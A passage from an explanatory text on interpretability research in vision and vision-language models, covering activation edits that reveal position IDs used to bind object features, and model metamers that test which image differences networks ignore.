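2. Select the position ID of the other animal.
3. Use that ID to retrieve the other animal's features from the image.

Assouel and colleagues first used images of coloured shapes to look for the attention heads that carry out each step. They copied a head's output from one run of the model into another, for example from a run in which the two shapes had swapped places, and measured how far this moved the model towards the answer they predicted. If the original answer led by 3 before the copy and the predicted answer led by 1 afterwards, the head's score was 4. In Qwen2-VL, one of the models, the heads for the three steps were mostly in layers 12–16, 18–19 and 20–27 respectively, the expected order.

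The main test used 200 photorealistic computer-generated images, each showing two animals of different colours, one clearly to the left of the other. The animals were camels, dolphins or elephants in green, red or white, and the setting was a beach, a salt desert or a museum.

For each head, the researchers averaged its output over many inputs in which the animal to be described was on the left, which gave d₀, and over many in which it was on the right, which gave d₁. To redirect the model from right to left, they changed the head's output o to

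o + α(d₀ − d₁)

where α sets the strength of the edit. They edited the heads for each of the three steps in separate tests. For the heads that retrieve features, they edited the queries instead of the outputs. The image and the prompt stayed the same.

Without the edit, the model should continue with the green camel. The edit should make it return to the left side of the image and describe the dolphin again, changing the colour from green to red. The edit produced the predicted colour more than 79% of the time for each of the three sets of heads in all seven models. These were open models from the Qwen and LLaVA families with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

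This is much stronger evidence of use than a correlation or a probe. The images contained only three animal colours, so an edit that made the model name one of them at random would give the predicted colour about a third of the time. The 79% is somewhat inflated, though, because Assouel and colleagues tried many combinations of strength and number of heads and reported the best one.

In an earlier version of the study, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) showed Qwen2-VL images of four coloured shapes and asked for the colour of one of them. They swapped the position IDs of two shapes by editing the keys of their image patches, which determine how much attention the patches receive. When they did this in layers 21–28, the model gave the other shape's colour 93% to 99% of the time. The same edit in earlier layers was far less effective, so disturbing the keys is not enough by itself to switch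 the answer.

### Edits that correct mistakes

When an edit improves a model's answers, its effect is hard to explain as general damage. Assouel and colleagues estimated position IDs from a task in which models describe a missing object. They then added these IDs while the models answered a different kind of question, such as which colour is directly above a given object. Accuracy improved significantly in the five models that had room to improve.

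In the 2025 version, Assouel and colleagues also corrected some binding errors. Qwen2-VL made more mistakes when the objects in an image shared colours and shapes, and its position IDs were less distinct in those images. The researchers replaced the model's layer 18 activations at the last word of the prompt with average activations for the correct position, taken from images whose objects had little in common.

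| Grid | Objects with distinct features | Objects with shared features | Shared features, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 by 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The edit recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which shows that the later layers use the position they receive and that an unclear position causes some of the errors. It is not a practical fix, because choosing the right replacement requires knowing where the missing object is.

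### Position IDs do not identify individuals

A position ID links the features of one object within one image. Huang and colleagues measured this kind of binding, which differs from the grouping of patches in the DINOv2 experiment. A position ID does not identify an individual across images. If cars A and B swap places between two photographs, the "left" ID belongs to A in the first and to B in the second.

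An object's ID may change even when the object doesn't move. When Assouel and colleagues left one object in the centre of a grid and moved the others around it, the Qwen models' activations reflected the central object's position relative to the others more than its absolute position. The difference was less clear in the LLaVA models.

Other experiments suggest that vision-language models use location to bind features. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) compared two images with objects in the same places but opposite colours. Swapping the activations for the colour words between the two runs changed which colour the model favoured for an object. Swapping the activations for the word "backpack" had no effect. This second swap is a good control because the backpack was in the same place in both images, so replacing the word's activations should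 not change the location they carry.

The studies differ on where models store location. Assouel and colleagues conclude that position IDs are in the patches that cover each object, because editing the keys of those patches was enough to switch the answer. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) swapped left and right strips of the image's activations, choosing strips with squares of the same colour so that only the information about their order changed. Its results suggest that this information is spread over the background as well as the objects. Both could be right, because the strips came from the output of the image encoder, while the keys were edited later, in the language part of the model. Information that starts in the background could reach the objects' patches before that point.

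Interventions can also distinguish between mechanisms that normally give the same answer. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) built pairs of inputs for which a "positional" mechanism, such as one that selects the third item in a list, would predict one answer and a "symbolic" mechanism another. When the researchers copied activations between the inputs, models trained only on text gave the positional answer, while models also trained on images gave the symbolic one. Position here means a place in a sequence, not a location in a picture. The positional mechanism tends to fail on sequences longer than those in training, so two models that agree on short sequences can still differ on long ones.

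### Images with matching activations

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for very different images that a model processes in almost the same way, rather than editing its activations. They called these images model metamers, after metamers, the term for physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that people can't tell apart.

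To make a metamer of a photograph, they did the following:

1. They recorded the photograph's activations at one stage of a network.
2. They started with an image of random noise and computed its activations at the same stage.
3. They calculated how to change each pixel to bring the two sets of activations closer together, and adjusted the image slightly.
4. They repeated this many times without changing the network's weights.

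A metamer counted as successful only if, on three different measures, its activations matched the photograph's much more closely than the activations of random pairs of photographs matched each other. The network also had to put both images in the same class. People then classified photographs and metamers into 16 categories.

Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them easily. Metamers from late stages often looked like noise, and people's accuracy fell almost to chance (6.25% with 16 options). This happened in all ten standard object-recognition networks in the main experiments. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture gave similar results.

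Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly despite tiny changes designed to fool it. People recognised metamers from networks trained this way significantly more often, though still less often than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this benefit.

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Most of the metamers that people failed to recognise were also unrecognisable to other networks. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network, which similarity scores on ordinary photographs can miss. How well people recognised a network's metamers did not correlate significantly with how well the network predicted brain responses, and using RSA for the brain comparison led to similar conclusions.

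Later work supports the idea that many of these blind spots are specific to one network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) again found that late-layer metamers of single networks were unrecognisable. But matching the activations of several networks, by switching between them every few steps, could produce natural-looking images that people can recognise. Matching several networks rules out changes to the image that leave only one network's activations unchanged.

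The results also depend on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared metamers with images found without gradients, the calculations used in the third step above. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised the new images far more often than the metamers, even though the new images differed more from the original photographs. A network's unrecognisable metamers are therefore only some of the images to which it responds alike, and may not be typical of the rest. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to sample a network's metamers evenly.

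Metamers are harder to find for people, because the method requires access to a system's internal responses. *MAME* describes a way to guide the search with people's feedback instead.

### What matching activations prove

In a feedforward network, each stage depends only on the stages before it. If two images produce exactly the same activations at a stage that all the information passes through, every later stage and the output must also be the same, whatever task the network performs from that point on. In a vision transformer, the vectors for all the patches and the class token would have to match, since later layers combine information from all of them.

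Metamers match only approximately, so they give a weaker guarantee than an exact match would. If the later layers can magnify a difference by at most a factor of 50, activations that are 0.01 apart lead to outputs at most 0.5 apart. Whether that changes the model's answer depends on how close it was to choosing a different one. Adversarial images show that tiny differences can grow enough to change the answer, so it was important that Feather and colleagues also checked the classification.

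The guarantee also applies only to later stages of the same network. The two images can produce very different activations in earlier stages, and another network may treat them as completely different.

Whether unrecognisable metamers count against a network having a concept depends on which of the three meanings of "having a concept" is used. If the network only needs a boundary that separates photographs of cars from other photographs, they do not count against it, because its mistakes involve images that no camera is likely to produce. They do count against it if having the concept requires sorting unfamiliar cases correctly, since the network puts noise in the same category as a car. Metamers do not show that the network confuses ordinary cars with anything else, or which features it uses to recognise cars.

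A network could also pass the test without having human concepts. Feather and colleagues note that a model that copied its input would pass, because only the original photograph could match its activations. Such a model would keep every difference between images and not recognise anything.

The metamer experiments also tested only category recognition, because people chose from 16 kinds of object. To study individual identity, one could make a metamer of a photograph of car A, then show people new views of A and of a similar car B and ask which car the metamer shows. If they could tell that it was a car but not which one, the network would have kept enough information to identify the category but not the individual.

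A researcher could test identity more directly by editing VGGT's activations. The model's first stage processes each photograph separately, so the researcher could change the activations for a photograph of car A before the model compares them with those for another photograph. The edit would replace whatever distinguishes A from car B in every view with B's equivalent, and leave the viewpoint information unchanged. If VGGT uses the replaced information to match objects, its confidence should fall when it compares the edited activations with those for another view of A, and rise when it compares them with those for a view of B.
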